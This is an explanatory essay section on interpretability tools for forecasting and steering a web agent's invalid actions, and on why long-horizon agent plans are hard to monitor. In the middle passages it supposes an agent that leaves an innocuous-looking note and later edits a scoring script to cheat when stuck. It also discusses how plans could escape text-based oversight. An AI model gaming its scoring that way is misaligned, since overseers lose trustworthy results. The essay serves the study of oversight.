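### Forecasting a web agent's mistakes

Most of these experiments used short prompts or staged scenarios. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) tested standard interpretability tools on an agent that used live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. About a third of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a used car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't offer instead of clicking "Shop".

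A probe could predict these mistakes before the agent wrote the first token of its action. When comparing a mistaken action with a valid one, it gave the mistaken one a higher score about 80% of the time. The researchers then used a similar probe, from the point where the agent was about to name a page element, to steer the activations away from a mistake. This corrected 85% of the mistakes but turned 7% of the valid actions into mistakes. If those rates held for all the actions in the study, mistakes would fall from about 33% to 10%. However, an action counts as corrected if it is on the list, so it might still be a bad choice.

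The researchers could forecast and prevent most of the mistakes, but they couldn't explain them. They looked for the parts of the model responsible, and their best attempt at adjusting those parts corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in a data format called JSON, the probe's forecasts became much worse and steering lost much of its effect. Without an explanation, they couldn't have known in advance that this change would matter.

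This is the most realistic forecast among the experiments described here, but it covered only one action ahead and only one property of that action, whether it would be on the list. The researchers also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, and overseers are unlikely to have that many examples of a capable agent carrying out a serious deception.

### From one line to a working day

The plans that researchers have read inside language models extend only to the end of a line, a reply or an action, far short of the day-long jobs that agents now finish. Researchers may find longer plans with better tools, but a model's activations at any one moment may not contain a plan for the whole day.

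A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and Dehaene and Naccache point out that it has no activity of its own between inputs. It can use activations from earlier tokens, but only while those tokens remain in its context window. An agent on a long task often has to drop old text and rely on summaries, notes and files.

Suppose the agent with the timing script writes a note in its first hour: "If the main loop can't go faster, check how the score works." In the fifth hour, it gets stuck, reads the note and edits the script. Until then, the plan is in a file, where overseers could read it without special tools. But the note sounds innocent, so to learn whether the agent already meant to cheat when it wrote the note, they would have to examine its activations from the first hour.

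The agent could also reach the same result without a note. It might get stuck in the fifth hour, notice that it can edit the script, and decide to do so within a few sentences. In that case there would be no plan to read in the first hour, only a tendency to cheat when stuck. The planted-goal experiments suggest that researchers can sometimes detect such a tendency. To forecast the edit, they would also have to predict that the agent would get stuck and have permission to edit the script, which depends on the program and the computer as much as on the model.

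Causal tests are also harder on long tasks. To test the planned rhyme, researchers changed one activation and compared two versions of the same line. When a change makes an agent take a different action, the agent receives a different page or file, and after a few steps the changed run has little in common with the original. Aghzal and colleagues ran into this problem after a single step. They also found that an agent that had used a page element before could often choose it again from its history, even after they scrambled the list of actions. Changing one source of a decision may therefore have no effect if the agent has kept the same information somewhere else.

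Long transcripts are another obstacle. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing one layer throughout a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a longer transcript. The Jacobian lens needs little enough compute to run throughout a long job, but it would produce a list of words for every token and layer, and a person or another AI would have to work out which words belonged to a plan.

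How much of a long plan a model writes down also depends on how much it can do without writing. In AISI's maths tests, newer models could do far more without writing than earlier ones. If this trend continues, an agent will need fewer notes for a job of the same length, and overseers who read only its text will see less of its plan.
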